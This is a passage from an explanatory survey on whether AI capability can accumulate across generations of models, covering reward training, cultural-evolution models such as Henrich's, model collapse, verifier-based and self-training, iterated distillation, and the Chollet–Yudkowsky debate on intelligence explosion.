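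The dispute is therefore partly about definitions. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with 1 billion parameters through reward training on school mathematics. Between an early and a late stage, its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt per problem, and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. They concluded that the knowledge was already there, because the model could solve nearly every problem at the start. Others could read the rise at 256 attempts as evidence of new ability, though it means the model solved only three more of the 128 problems.

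Once researchers agree on the problems and the number of attempts, they can measure which model solves more. They need to allow enough attempts to rule out bad luck. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that, after reward training, solved problems its base model had missed in all 16 attempts, and concludes that these problems were beyond the base model. But a model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts still has a 44% chance of missing it 16 times in a row.

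On long tasks, a model can gain an ability without learning any new step. Yang found that nine of ten new steps a person had confirmed in the trained models' solutions also appeared in the base models' attempts. Suppose a task has 500 steps, all of which must go right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task about once in 140 billion attempts, too rarely for any practical amount of sampling to reveal. If training raises its reliability to 99.9% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time.

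Mistakes matter less in real tasks because a model can often notice and fix them, but a small failure can still make the whole task fail. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a base model's median failed run on long programming tasks passed 86% of the tests for the requested change. After reward training, the model completed some tasks it had failed before.

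## When each generation teaches the next

A trained model can help train another, which can help train a third. Capability can rise along such a chain even though each learner usually fails to learn some of what its teacher can do, because learners differ and the next generation can learn from the better ones. Capability rises only if each generation gains more from this selection than it loses.

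A sentence whispered from person to person around a table only gets worse, because each listener hears one version and can't tell whether it is right. Baking in a village can improve as it is passed on, because the bakers' loaves vary, anyone can taste them, and next year's apprentices can learn from whoever bakes the best one.

### Henrich's model of skill

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned this into a formula. N people practise a skill, such as making nets, and every learner tries to copy the most skilled of them. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α. Copies also vary, by an amount that β measures, so a few learners end up better than the person they copied. The average skill then changes in each generation by

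change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The formula follows from Henrich's use of a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer upper tail, to model the spread of copies. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak, so the average learner loses α − 0.577β in copying. Choosing the best of N people as the teacher gives a gain of β ln N, because that person is on average that much better than the group as a whole. The formula is the gain minus the loss.

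With α = 4 and β = 1, the loss is 3.42. The best of ten people is 2.30 above the average, so a group of ten loses 1.12 in skill per generation, while a group of 100 gains 1.18. The break-even point is e^(4 − 0.577), or 30.7 people, so skill rises only if at least 31 people learn from the best. A harder skill with α = 7 needs 616 people. Variation among copies helps because learners ignore the bad copies and imitate the best one. If β were 2, five people would be enough for the first skill.

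Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania stopped making some tools after rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. One site had 3 stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago, and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared, while stone tools improved slightly. Henrich suggests that the smaller pool of learners was large enough to sustain simple skills but not complex ones.

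The main criticism is of the assumption that everyone copies the best person. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, point out that population size makes no difference in simulations where learners copy only a parent or the most common practice. Field studies suggest that parents do most of the teaching in small societies. Henrich had allowed for some teaching by parents. In his model, this slows the change without moving the threshold, but some learners must still copy the best person.

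Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the history. Bone points were easier to make than the baskets and bark canoes that Tasmanians went on making. Of eight studies that tested population size alongside other possible causes, six found that it had no effect on the complexity of a society's culture. Some evidence does support Henrich. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more tools, and more complex ones.

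The choice of curve matters less. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, replaced the Gumbel distribution with an ordinary bell curve and still found that small groups lose complex skills, though the effect was weaker. He warns that the model probably overstates how much a growing population gains, again because real learners don't always find the best teacher.

These objections are serious for archaeology but matter less for machines. A developer with a reliable verifier can make the disputed assumption true by having a model write N answers and training the next model only on the best one. Under Henrich's curve, the gain still grows with the logarithm of N, so each tenfold increase in the number of answers adds only 2.3β.

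### A wheel that improved without being understood

In laboratory experiments, chains of learners have passed on paper aeroplanes or baskets. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such studies, improvements accumulate more easily when people can teach or talk to each other, and in groups that are larger or only partly connected.

In 2019, researchers in Lille reported an experiment that measured both how well each generation did and how much it understood. Students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. They worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and saw the result of each one, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next student.

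On their last try, first-generation students built wheels that averaged 123.6 metres per hour, and fifth-generation students built wheels that averaged 145.7. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains achieved around 70% of the improvement possible after the first generation. Each student also judged which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first generation got 4.6 right on average, and the fifth got 4.5. Guessing at random among the three permitted answers would have given an average of 3.3.

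In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved at about the same rate. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and on where the centre of mass lies, but only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better than other students did, but the other factor less well. They also tried a narrower range of wheels. A teacher's incomplete explanation can therefore reduce the variation the chain needs.

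In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) partly repeated the study with 90 people in Gothenburg and found the same general trends. They argue that the experiment records what people do, so it can't show that reasoning played no part. An earlier repetition in Lyon had led its researchers to emphasise individual technical reasoning. In all three experiments, new participants often began with a slower wheel than the one they had inherited, apparently because they wanted to explore for themselves. Even so, the wheels were close to the maximum speed by the fourth generation.

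The students did not need a correct theory because a clock gave each of them an accurate result after every try. They could discard a bad change without knowing why it was bad. The experiment is good evidence that results can improve along a chain of students who don't understand why, but it isn't evidence that this can happen without accurate feedback.

### Nicaraguan Sign Language

Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another and no common sign language. This changed when a school in Managua began bringing deaf children together. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* reports that the school grew from 25 deaf students in 1974 to 251 in 1983. Teachers taught in Spanish, with little success. But the children developed signs to use among themselves, and each new group learned from those already there.

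*Children creating core properties of language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004) compared 30 signers who had joined this community at different times. All had learned to sign by age six. Each watched a cartoon and retold it to another signer. Ten hearing people told the story in Spanish, and the researchers studied the gestures they made while speaking.

A movement such as rolling down a hill has both a manner (rolling) and a path (down). A gesture can show both at once if the hand circles as it moves down. Languages usually separate them, as English does in "roll down", so that a speaker can combine each part with others.

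| Group | Manner and path at the same time | Manner and path one after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures of Spanish speakers | 100% | 0% |
| Signers who joined before 1984 | 73% | 27% |
| Signers who joined in 1984–1993 | 32% | 78% |
| Signers who joined after 1993 | 38% | 73% |

Some expressions did both, so a row can add up to more than 100%.

Separating the parts loses information at first, because "roll" followed by "descend" could mean that somebody rolled and then descended. To show that two things happened together, the signers repeated the first sign after the second, as in "roll descend roll". Signers from every group used this pattern, but the Spanish speakers never used it in their gestures.

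The earliest signers, who were adults by the time of the study, still signed in a way closer to gesture, so the later change came from children. Bower, in *Deaf kids establish own sign language*, quotes an earlier study that credits groups of children aged ten and younger with creating the language. Like Simon, these children developed a more orderly language than the one they saw. The gain came from the way children learn, by breaking a movement into parts and putting the parts in order, so they did not need a better signer to copy.

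The study had only ten signers in each group, and it measured the structure of their language, not how well they understood each other. The last group also showed no more of this structure than the group before it. Learners' habits may therefore add structure quickly in the early generations of a chain and little after that.

### What models lose when they learn from models

Much of the text that future language models learn from may come from earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied what happens when this continues for several generations in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They define *model collapse* as a process in which models first lose rare cases and eventually produce output that bears little resemblance to the original data.

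A bell curve can show how variation shrinks from one generation to the next. Suppose a program receives 100 measurements and calculates their average and their variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. It then draws 100 new numbers from a bell curve with the same average and variance, and the next program repeats the process using only those numbers. The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so the calculated variance is on average 1% too small. After 100 rounds, an average of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the original variance remains.

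The centre of the curve also drifts, because each sample's average is slightly off. After 100 rounds, its average squared distance from the true centre equals the other 63% of the original variance. The later programs therefore produce numbers that are closer together, but their centre is, on average, further from the true one.

A statistician can correct the variance by dividing by 99 instead of 100, and Shumailov and colleagues' theorem assumes this correction. It stops the average variance across many chains from shrinking, but the theorem shows that the variance still eventually goes to zero in practically every chain. After 100 rounds, a typical chain has only about 36% of its original variance, while a few chains with unusually wide curves keep the average up.

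Rare cases disappear for a simpler reason, which is that samples often miss them. A phrase that appears in one text out of 200 has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 texts. A model that learns only from that sample is unlikely to produce the phrase, so its successors' training data will probably lack it too. Besides sampling errors, Shumailov and colleagues name two sources of loss that remain even with unlimited data: a model may be unable to represent the original data, and its training method may fail to find the best fit.

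They tested a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text. The first model was trained on the real text. It then read each 64-token passage and wrote the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial data set of the same size for the next model. They measured performance by *perplexity*, where a score of 34 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Training on real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations did worse on real text but still learned part of the task. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor, though these models also trained for twice as long.

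The models generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which probably made the narrowing worse because this method leaves out rare wording more often than random sampling from the model's probabilities would. Over the generations, the models produced more and more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced.

Narrowing does not always reduce capability. The chess networks trained on weak players improved when they kept to the most common moves, because most blunders were rare. If a task has one right answer and most of the data contain it, losing the rare answers does no harm. But a model that has to answer questions about rare diseases, or produce many different attempts for a verifier to choose from, loses capability as its outputs become more alike.

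### Old data, fresh data and filters

The simplest remedy is to stop throwing data away. In the bell-curve example, each program could add its 100 new numbers to all the earlier ones, including the original measurements. The expected variance then shrinks in round s by a factor of only

1 − 1/(100s²),

because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. The product of all these factors is 0.984, so the curve keeps about 98% of its variance however many rounds follow. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) reports that accumulating data in this way has also proved more robust in research on generative models. It protects what the first generation knew, but adds nothing that the first generation didn't know.

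Fresh human data can help, but researchers seem to disagree about how much is needed. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable when generated data fully replace real data, but argues that even 1% of real data changes this outcome. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) describes small, fixed shares of real data as insufficient and concludes that more is needed than earlier work implied. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that as little as 0.1% of generated data can halt a model's progress.

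These results partly answer different questions. If one of the 100 numbers in each round of the bell-curve example is a new real measurement, the variance settles at about 66% of the original. With ten, it settles at about 95%. One percent of real data is therefore enough to prevent complete collapse but not to preserve the original curve. The proof about 0.1% concerns whether a model keeps improving as its data grow. If a fixed share of the data repeats an earlier model's mistakes, adding more of the same mixture won't remove the resulting systematic error.

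Factors other than the amount of real data also matter. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites findings that stability depends on how good the first model was and how the size of the training set changes over time. Developers could also try to remove generated text before training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) mentions proposals to watermark such text so that a filter can recognise it.

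A verifier can do more than slow the loss, because it adds information in every round. Suppose a model's estimates are 0.5 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A verifier that accepts only estimates within 1 of the truth rejects more of the high ones than the low ones, so the accepted estimates are only 0.14 too high on average. If each new model learns the average of the accepted estimates and has the same standard deviation, the average error falls to 0.04 after the second round and 0.01 after the third.

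The scatter is essential, because if every estimate were exactly 0.5 too high, all of them would pass and the next model would learn the same mistake.

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, proved a general version of this for linear regression. When the verifier's tolerance is small enough compared with the scatter, and each round retrains all the model's weights, the error inherited from the first model shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. This error can't fall quickly when the tolerance is large compared with the scatter.

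They also found that a stricter verifier does not always produce a better model. It accepts fewer answers, which leaves fewer examples to average out random errors. If the model's systematic errors are large compared with the random variation in its answers, the verifier mostly accepts cases the model already gets right, so the next model learns little from them. When training changes only some of the weights, errors in the others still affect which answers pass and can keep distorting the result, so making the verifier stricter may help at first and do harm later.

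Sheen and Zhou assume that the verifier measures every error exactly. In the example above, a verifier whose accepted range was centred 0.2 too high would lead the chain to an answer 0.2 too high and keep it there in further rounds. Filtering by human opinion has the same weakness. According to *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, retraining on outputs that people or a reward model have selected gradually optimises for their preferences. This can prevent collapse, but the chain then picks up any flaws in those preferences. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites work showing that biased selection can make collapse happen sooner.

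### Where self-training levels off

A model without an outside verifier can still judge its own answers and train on those it accepts. Suppose it answers 60% of questions correctly at first, and accepts 80% of its right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones. Among the accepted answers, 0.48/(0.48 + 0.16), or 75%, are right. If each new model is as accurate as the answers it was trained on and judges equally well, that share rises to 86% in the second round and 92% in the third.

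This calculation is too optimistic because it treats all mistakes alike. A model with a misconception will tend to accept its wrong answer for the same reason it gave that answer. More rounds won't correct such mistakes and may make the model worse, because each round reinforces the answers it already tends to give.

Other researchers have found similar limits in practice. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites studies in which self-improvement plateaued or reversed. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that when models repeatedly revise their own text, improvement usually stops within a few rounds. It attributes this mainly to unreliable self-judgement, and adds that models often fail to correct a mistake even when shown where it is.

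### Iterated distillation and amplification

A chain can also improve if each model learns from something more capable than its predecessor. A model that takes an hour over a question, or divides it among a hundred copies of itself, may give a better answer than it could give at once. *Iterated distillation and amplification* uses this in three steps:

1. Amplification: the current model answers hard questions with extra time, several copies, or smaller questions that it answers first.
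2. Distillation: a new model learns to give those answers directly.
3. The new model replaces the old one, and the process starts again with harder questions.

Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described a version of this in 2018, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* names it as its closest precedent. AlphaZero's training follows the same pattern, with search as the amplifier. Amplification adds the results of calculation but no new facts about the world, unless the system can look things up or run tests.

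Errors can build up quickly in such a chain. Suppose a model fails on 1% of problems of a certain size. The amplified system splits a problem twice as large into two halves and combines the answers without error. It fails if either half is wrong, which happens about 2% of the time. If the new model learns to match this system, and each later generation doubles the problem size again, then after six generations the problems are 64 times as large and the failure rate is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%.

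Repeating the work can prevent this. If the system attempts each doubled problem three times and takes the majority answer, and if its mistakes are independent, the failure rate in the first generation is about 0.12% instead of 2%, and it keeps falling in later generations. This works only if the chain starts with a failure rate below about 11%. Above that, the rate rises over the generations. A chain that starts at 15%, for example, reaches 19% after one generation.

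Voting can't remove mistakes that all copies of the model share. If a shared mistake makes them always fail on 0.1% of the original problems, it alone makes 64% of the answers wrong after ten doublings. Imperfect distillation makes this worse, because a new model that has learned a wrong answer may repeat it in every attempt.

Errors therefore build up unless the amplified system improves on the current model by more than the next model loses in learning from it. The amplified system's remaining mistakes also have to vary enough for repetition to remove them, or something outside the chain has to catch them, as the results of finished games did for AlphaZero.

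### Building answers from smaller ones

*Compositional Self-Improvement* tested a chain of this kind. Small networks learned three tasks on short examples: finding a route through a grid, adding numbers, and finding the longest run of one symbol in a string. In each round, the researchers combined a network's answers to smaller problems into an answer to a larger one, then trained the network to give that answer directly. Continued training on examples of the original size helped it retain what it had learned. The networks learned to solve a wider range of problems in all three tasks. When they instead trained on their own direct answers to the larger problems, they made little or no progress in addition and route finding.

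The outcome depended heavily on the models' initial accuracy. Models that initially solved 99.4% of one-room grids solved 80.9% of grids with 2 to 13 rooms after twelve rounds. Models that began at 79.9% reached only 19.4% and levelled off earlier. If the models had failed on each room independently at their original rate, they would have averaged about 96% and 25% on the larger grids. Both groups did worse than that, so they probably lost accuracy in training as well as in combining answers.

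The addition task shows what happens when the rule for combining answers is wrong. The researchers split long numbers into blocks, had the model add each block, and wrote the sums side by side. This works for 1133 + 2244, because 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 give 3377. It fails for 1160 + 2245, because the blocks give 33 and 105, which make 33105 instead of 3405. Training on labels made this way improved the model at first and then made it worse. When the researchers removed every example with a carry between blocks, the model started improving again and could solve the kind of sums they had removed. It may have learned to carry within blocks and then done the same between them.

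Filtering did not help with finding the longest run of a symbol. The rule labelled a joined string with the longer of the two original strings' longest runs, so it missed any run that continued across the join. Removing the mislabelled examples left only correct labels, but no examples in which joining the strings made a longer run. Accuracy was close to zero when the run across the join was three symbols longer than either string's own longest run. Further rounds couldn't fix this, because the procedure never produced correctly labelled examples of this kind.

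The researchers proved that the share of wrong labels is at most ε + ξ, where ε is the chance that the model gets at least one part wrong and ξ is the chance that correct parts still combine into a wrong answer. Composed labels are sure to be more accurate than the model's direct answers if ε + ξ is smaller than the model's error rate on the larger problems. For example, if a question has four parts and the model gets each wrong 5% of the time, ε is at most 20%. If the rule for combining the parts is valid, ξ is zero, so the labels are an improvement if the model fails on more than 20% of the full questions.

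Better labels do not guarantee that the next model is better. The theorem allows the new model's error rate to be up to twice that of its labels, plus terms for limited data and imperfect training. In the example, it would guarantee improvement only if the direct error rate were above 40%. A model can still improve if the rate is lower, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The method also worked on more realistic tasks, with similar limits. A language model with 2 billion parameters learned to write chains of computer commands after training on its own commands for the separate steps. It was right on 88% of chains of two to six commands when all the commands had appeared in training chains. This fell to 73% when one command had appeared only on its own, and to 46% when all of them had. On questions that required several facts in sequence, the 2-billion-parameter model got 45% of its first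 labels right, compared with 65% for a model with 9 billion. The 2-billion-parameter model also improved the least.

Labels with many errors can still be useful if later training uses a verifier. In the string-function experiments mentioned earlier, reward training worked far better after a warm-up on combined examples, even though only 77% of the composed solutions in the warm-up were right for chains of five functions. On programs made of three Python functions, a warm-up followed by reward training reached 55.6% with half the compute that reward training alone needed to reach 54.3%.

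## Must non-human intelligence be built up slowly?

A newborn today can grow up to be a physicist because hundreds of generations have left behind a language, schools and a body of physics to learn. A machine more intelligent than any person would have no such inheritance at its own level. On one view, it would therefore need a long chain of predecessors, just as people did. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

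1. A mind can reach only what its upbringing and culture can teach it.
2. No culture exists for minds above the human level.
3. Each generation can go only a little beyond its teachers.
4. Superhuman intelligence therefore needs many generations, each adding to the material that educates the next.

The conclusion is about the number of generations, so it doesn't show that the process would be slow without a further premise about how long each generation takes.

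### Chollet's version

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, defended something close to the first premise in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea Chollet was attacking to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

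Chollet thought this placed too much of intelligence inside the individual. He asked readers to imagine a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would have spoken a language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Their surroundings, not their brain, would have limited what they could do, and he thought the same was true of people today. He expected that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does.

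He also pointed out that none of the billions of people who have lived has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own. In his view, only a whole civilisation could do that. When he considered whether the resulting AIs could develop AI greater than themselves, he wrote, "No, no more than any of us can."

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He set out to test Chollet's arguments, not to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

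### Chiang's version

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related argument in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (The New Yorker, 2021). He saw no reason to believe that someone with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise another person's IQ from 300 to 350, as an intelligence explosion would require.

One of his examples is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Suppose a programmer has a slow compiler, C1, and writes the code for a better one. Translating that code with C1 gives C2, which produces fast programs but runs slowly itself. Translating the same code again with C2 gives C3, which produces fast programs and also runs fast. The compiler has improved itself, but another round would bring no gain. To improve it further, somebody would need a new idea about how to write compilers.

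Chiang thought that this kind of repeated improvement happens in civilisations, not in individuals. In *Until Its Time Comes*, De Vries mentions Chiang's comparison with the Manhattan Project, which drew on the populations of the United States and Europe. Chiang wrote that running an AI as capable as an average programmer at 100 times normal speed for a year would be like locking that programmer in a room for a century with a single task. The programmer would have no colleagues and no new tools except the ones they made.

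### A version for language models

Another form of the argument concerns language models trained to imitate human text. Such a model gets better at imitating people as it grows, but a perfect imitation of an average person still has average ability. The text includes little by the most capable people and nothing by anyone far beyond them. On an IQ-like scale, a good model might extrapolate from writers between 80 and 160 to a level of perhaps 240. To go much further, it would need about an internet's worth of text written by systems at that level.

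The new text would have to supply more than examples of clever reasoning. A brilliant person among less able people lacks teachers and colleagues of equal ability, and the work of equally able predecessors. A machine at a new level of ability would lack the same things until others like it existed and had produced work of their own.

The computing power needed to produce this culture rises steeply with capability. Suppose a system k times as capable needs k times as much computing power to run and k times as much text to learn from. If systems at the new level write that text, the total computing power needed to write it is multiplied by k². Going from 100 to 240 makes k equal to 2.4, so the new library takes 5.76 times as much computing power to write as one written at the 100 level.

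If capability doubles in each generation, the computation required quadruples. If the available computing power only doubles each generation, each generation takes twice as long as the one before. If the first generation takes one year, the first four take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 years, and the fifth takes 16.

Under this calculation, the first steps beyond human ability could still be fast. While computer hardware is improving quickly, computing power can grow faster than k², so generations need not get longer. Progress would slow once chips approached their physical limits. Mathematics and perhaps programming could be exceptions, because a computer can check answers in them with little computation. The argument therefore implies that far superhuman mathematicians could arrive long before equally capable scientists.

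### Feral children

Chollet supported his first premise with the example of feral children, who grow up without human company. He wrote that they do not develop human intelligence and cannot acquire language when they return to society.

Yudkowsky replied that children may need culture only because it was reliably present as humans evolved. The visual part of the brain does not develop well without light in childhood, yet light does not supply the plan for building it. Much of that plan is in the genes, and it evolved to depend on light because nearly every child has had it. If one child in ten had grown up in darkness, humans might have evolved a visual system that develops without light. Feral children are therefore evidence that human development depends on other people, but they don't show how much information those people supply.

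Feral children are also poor evidence because most have lacked care and proper food as well as culture. The deaf children in Nicaragua are a better test of the effects of lacking a language, since they had one another. They had no sign language to copy, yet they and the groups that followed built one within a few decades. Evidently, a group of learners can create much of what a lone child would have to be taught. But the language became more structured as new groups joined, as we would expect from the third premise.

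### Knowledge outside the individual

Stronger evidence for the first premise comes from ordinary adults. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that draws on Henrich's work on culture, gives the example of European explorers who starved in the Arctic, where Inuit communities knew how to build igloos, hunt the local animals and make suitable clothing. The explorers were as intelligent as the Inuit, but they had spent their lives in Europe learning other skills.

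Another of its examples is arithmetic. Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years. The more convenient Hindu-Arabic numerals reached them largely through translations of Arabic books in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Schoolchildren now take a few years to learn a system that generations of able Romans did not invent.

The same essay argues that child prodigies seldom contribute much to science as adults. It says they absorb existing knowledge early but find adding to it as hard as anyone else does. A reader objected in the comments that this is unsurprising, because few people of any kind make great contributions. To support its claim, the essay would need figures comparing prodigies with others who had the same education, but it gives none.

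The essay also claims that humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in individual intelligence, and that our real advantage is a strong drive to imitate. But a drive to imitate is a property of the learner. A chimpanzee in a human home has access to much of the same culture as the children there, yet learns far less from it. How capable a mind can become therefore depends on both the culture and the learner, and a better learner may get more out of existing culture.

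Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish "intelligence", an individual's own mental capacity, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems, including with tools. People today have much more techne than people 10,000 years ago but not much more intelligence. Chollet was right that much of what looks like intelligence is techne. But an AI need not build up human techne from nothing, because people have written a great deal of it down. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes a model's access to this techne as limited, since the model learns from a culture's writing without taking part in its institutions.

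### Learning without a teacher above you

The second premise is that no culture exists for minds above the human level. Human civilisation was once in a similar position, with no older civilisation to teach it. Yudkowsky described its history as a kind of self-play and remarked that "we didn't learn from aliens". Human history therefore shows that learners can produce the culture they need without an outside teacher. But people took thousands of years, so their example doesn't show that it can be done quickly.

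Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as an example of how quickly an AI can learn. It surpassed centuries of accumulated Go knowledge in days. A talented person who had to invent Go strategy alone would lose to a professional, but AlphaGo Zero did not need what earlier players had learned. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a general AI could not similarly surpass what people know about reasoning and scientific research.

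*Limits to Learning* replies that Go gave the program virtually unlimited practice. The rules of Go are exact, and a computer can simulate millions of games. People designed Go, so a simulation of it leaves nothing out. A simulation of a disease or an economy leaves out whatever its designers don't know, and a learner can't discover those things by practising inside it.

This is a good objection to treating Go as typical, but it leaves open how much experience a general learner would need. Yudkowsky argued that Chollet had moved too easily from "some experience is necessary" to "so much is necessary that learning must be slow". He illustrated the role of experience with a biased coin. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads, after M heads and N tails, as

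(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

The rule starts at 50%, with no information about the coin's bias. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, a typical run of 200 flips gives 146 heads, and the rule's estimate is then 147/202, or 72.8%. Someone who knew the bias in advance would have predicted better only in the early flips. The rule works equally well for a coin that favours tails, so a learner can be quite general without losing much accuracy.

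Other questions need far more data. Telling a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one takes around 10,000 flips. That takes under three hours at one flip per second, and much less if many such coins are flipped at once. But some experiments must run one after another, because each depends on the result of the last. Ten such experiments take ten days if each lasts a day, and ten years if each needs a growing season. A faster mind could plan better experiments and perhaps need only five, but each of those would still take a growing season.

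A machine can also learn more from existing human writing than the second premise implies. No person can read all the published research in even one large field. In August, for example, Claude reached its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis by combining work that mathematicians had already published. A machine can look for unnoticed implications of what people have written before it needs a culture written by its superiors.

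### How far one generation can go

Chollet supported the third premise with the record of exceptional people. If a better brain made an enormous difference, he argued, people with very high IQs would be solving problems long thought unsolvable and taking over the world. Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed on this point. He cited William James Sidis, a famous prodigy who had a rather sad life, as a reminder that intelligence alone rarely gives people great influence.

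Yudkowsky replied that all human brains share nearly the same design. If a new mental ability needed ten separate genetic parts, and half the population had each part, only about one person in a thousand (0.5¹⁰) would have all ten. Evolution could not refine a combination that rare, so complex abilities end up shared by the whole species. Einstein's brain was not 100 times the usual size and did not run 10,000 times faster. We can therefore infer little about what a different design could do from the gap between clever and average people, just as no one could have inferred whether people could build a rocket from the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build one.

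This reply shows that we can't infer a general limit from human talent. But it doesn't show that a better design is easy to find, or that each design would make the next one easier to find. In *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, cowtrix tries to make progress seem more likely by dividing it into smaller steps. If raising an IQ from 300 to 350 seems impossible, raising it to 301 may not, and fifty such steps reach 350.

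That works only if the steps don't shrink too fast. If the first step adds one point and each later step adds 10% less than the one before, the total can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten points. Chiang's compiler is an extreme case in which the gains stop after two rounds. AlphaZero improved for much longer because its search kept finding moves that the network had missed. Neither example shows whether AI design is more like the compiler or more like chess.

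Chollet also argued that no individual has built a greater intelligence alone. Crivello's main reply, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, is that nobody would run only one copy of a successful AI, since a developer who has trained one can run a million. Even if only something like a civilisation can design a greater intelligence, as Chollet claims, a million AIs with a shared library might be similar enough to a civilisation to do it.

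However, a crowd does not automatically have the abilities of a civilisation. In the game Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who discussed their moves online with guidance from four strong players. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that people combine their thinking badly because speech is slow. Crivello cites a similar case in which 1.2 million people jointly controlled a video game and took 394 hours to finish it, while a child can finish it in about 25.

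AIs might combine their work better than humans do, since they can exchange far more information, but copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. *TerraLingua* (2026) tested whether groups of language-model agents could build up a culture in a simulated world. In some conditions, the agents extended one another's creations and formed institutions, but they needed access to earlier agents' work, a manageable amount to think about, and surroundings in which the population could survive. Otherwise, their societies collapsed or stopped building on earlier work.

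### The number of generations and their length

If the argument is right and superhuman intelligence takes 20 generations, the total time depends on how long a generation lasts. With generations of 25 years, roughly the human length, the process takes 500 years, and with generations of six months it takes ten years. The premises about culture and teachers are the same in both cases.

Ord calls the time each round of such a loop takes its *generation time*, and treats it separately from how much each round improves the system. AI development includes loops of very different lengths. Developing a new generation of chipmaking tools can take decades, while improving a model's pretraining takes months. An AI can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of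 improvements quickly unless the other parts improve too.

Human generations are long partly because every child has to learn from scratch. A researcher may spend 20 years learning what earlier researchers knew before adding anything to it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can copy a trained model with everything it has learned. Identical copies can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to their weights, whereas people have to put what they know into words, which their listeners then have to interpret.

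Genewein and colleagues also distinguish changes to an AI's design, which they compare to genetic evolution, from the accumulation of useful products such as proofs, software and notes, which they compare to cultural evolution. A model can use another model's proof as soon as it is written, with no need to train a new model, so one generation of models can add many layers to the library that, according to the argument, must come first. They therefore think it plausible that the culture of highly capable AIs would eventually develop much faster than human culture does now.

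The pace of human cultural change also isn't fixed. Writing, printing and digital networks each made it easier to keep and share knowledge. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work, provided that more people work in parallel and repeat less of each other's work. The many thousands of years that the first steps of human culture took are therefore a poor guide to how long later steps must take.

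Faster thinking would shorten some stages of AI research more than others. Chollet wrote that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine AI researchers running 1,000 times faster, with computers but no new physical experiments. Yudkowsky guessed that progress might speed up only 50-fold, because the researchers would have to wait for their programs to run. At that rate, a century of AI research would take only two years. Crivello adds that companies already pay very large salaries for AI talent, which they probably wouldn't do if better brains made little difference.

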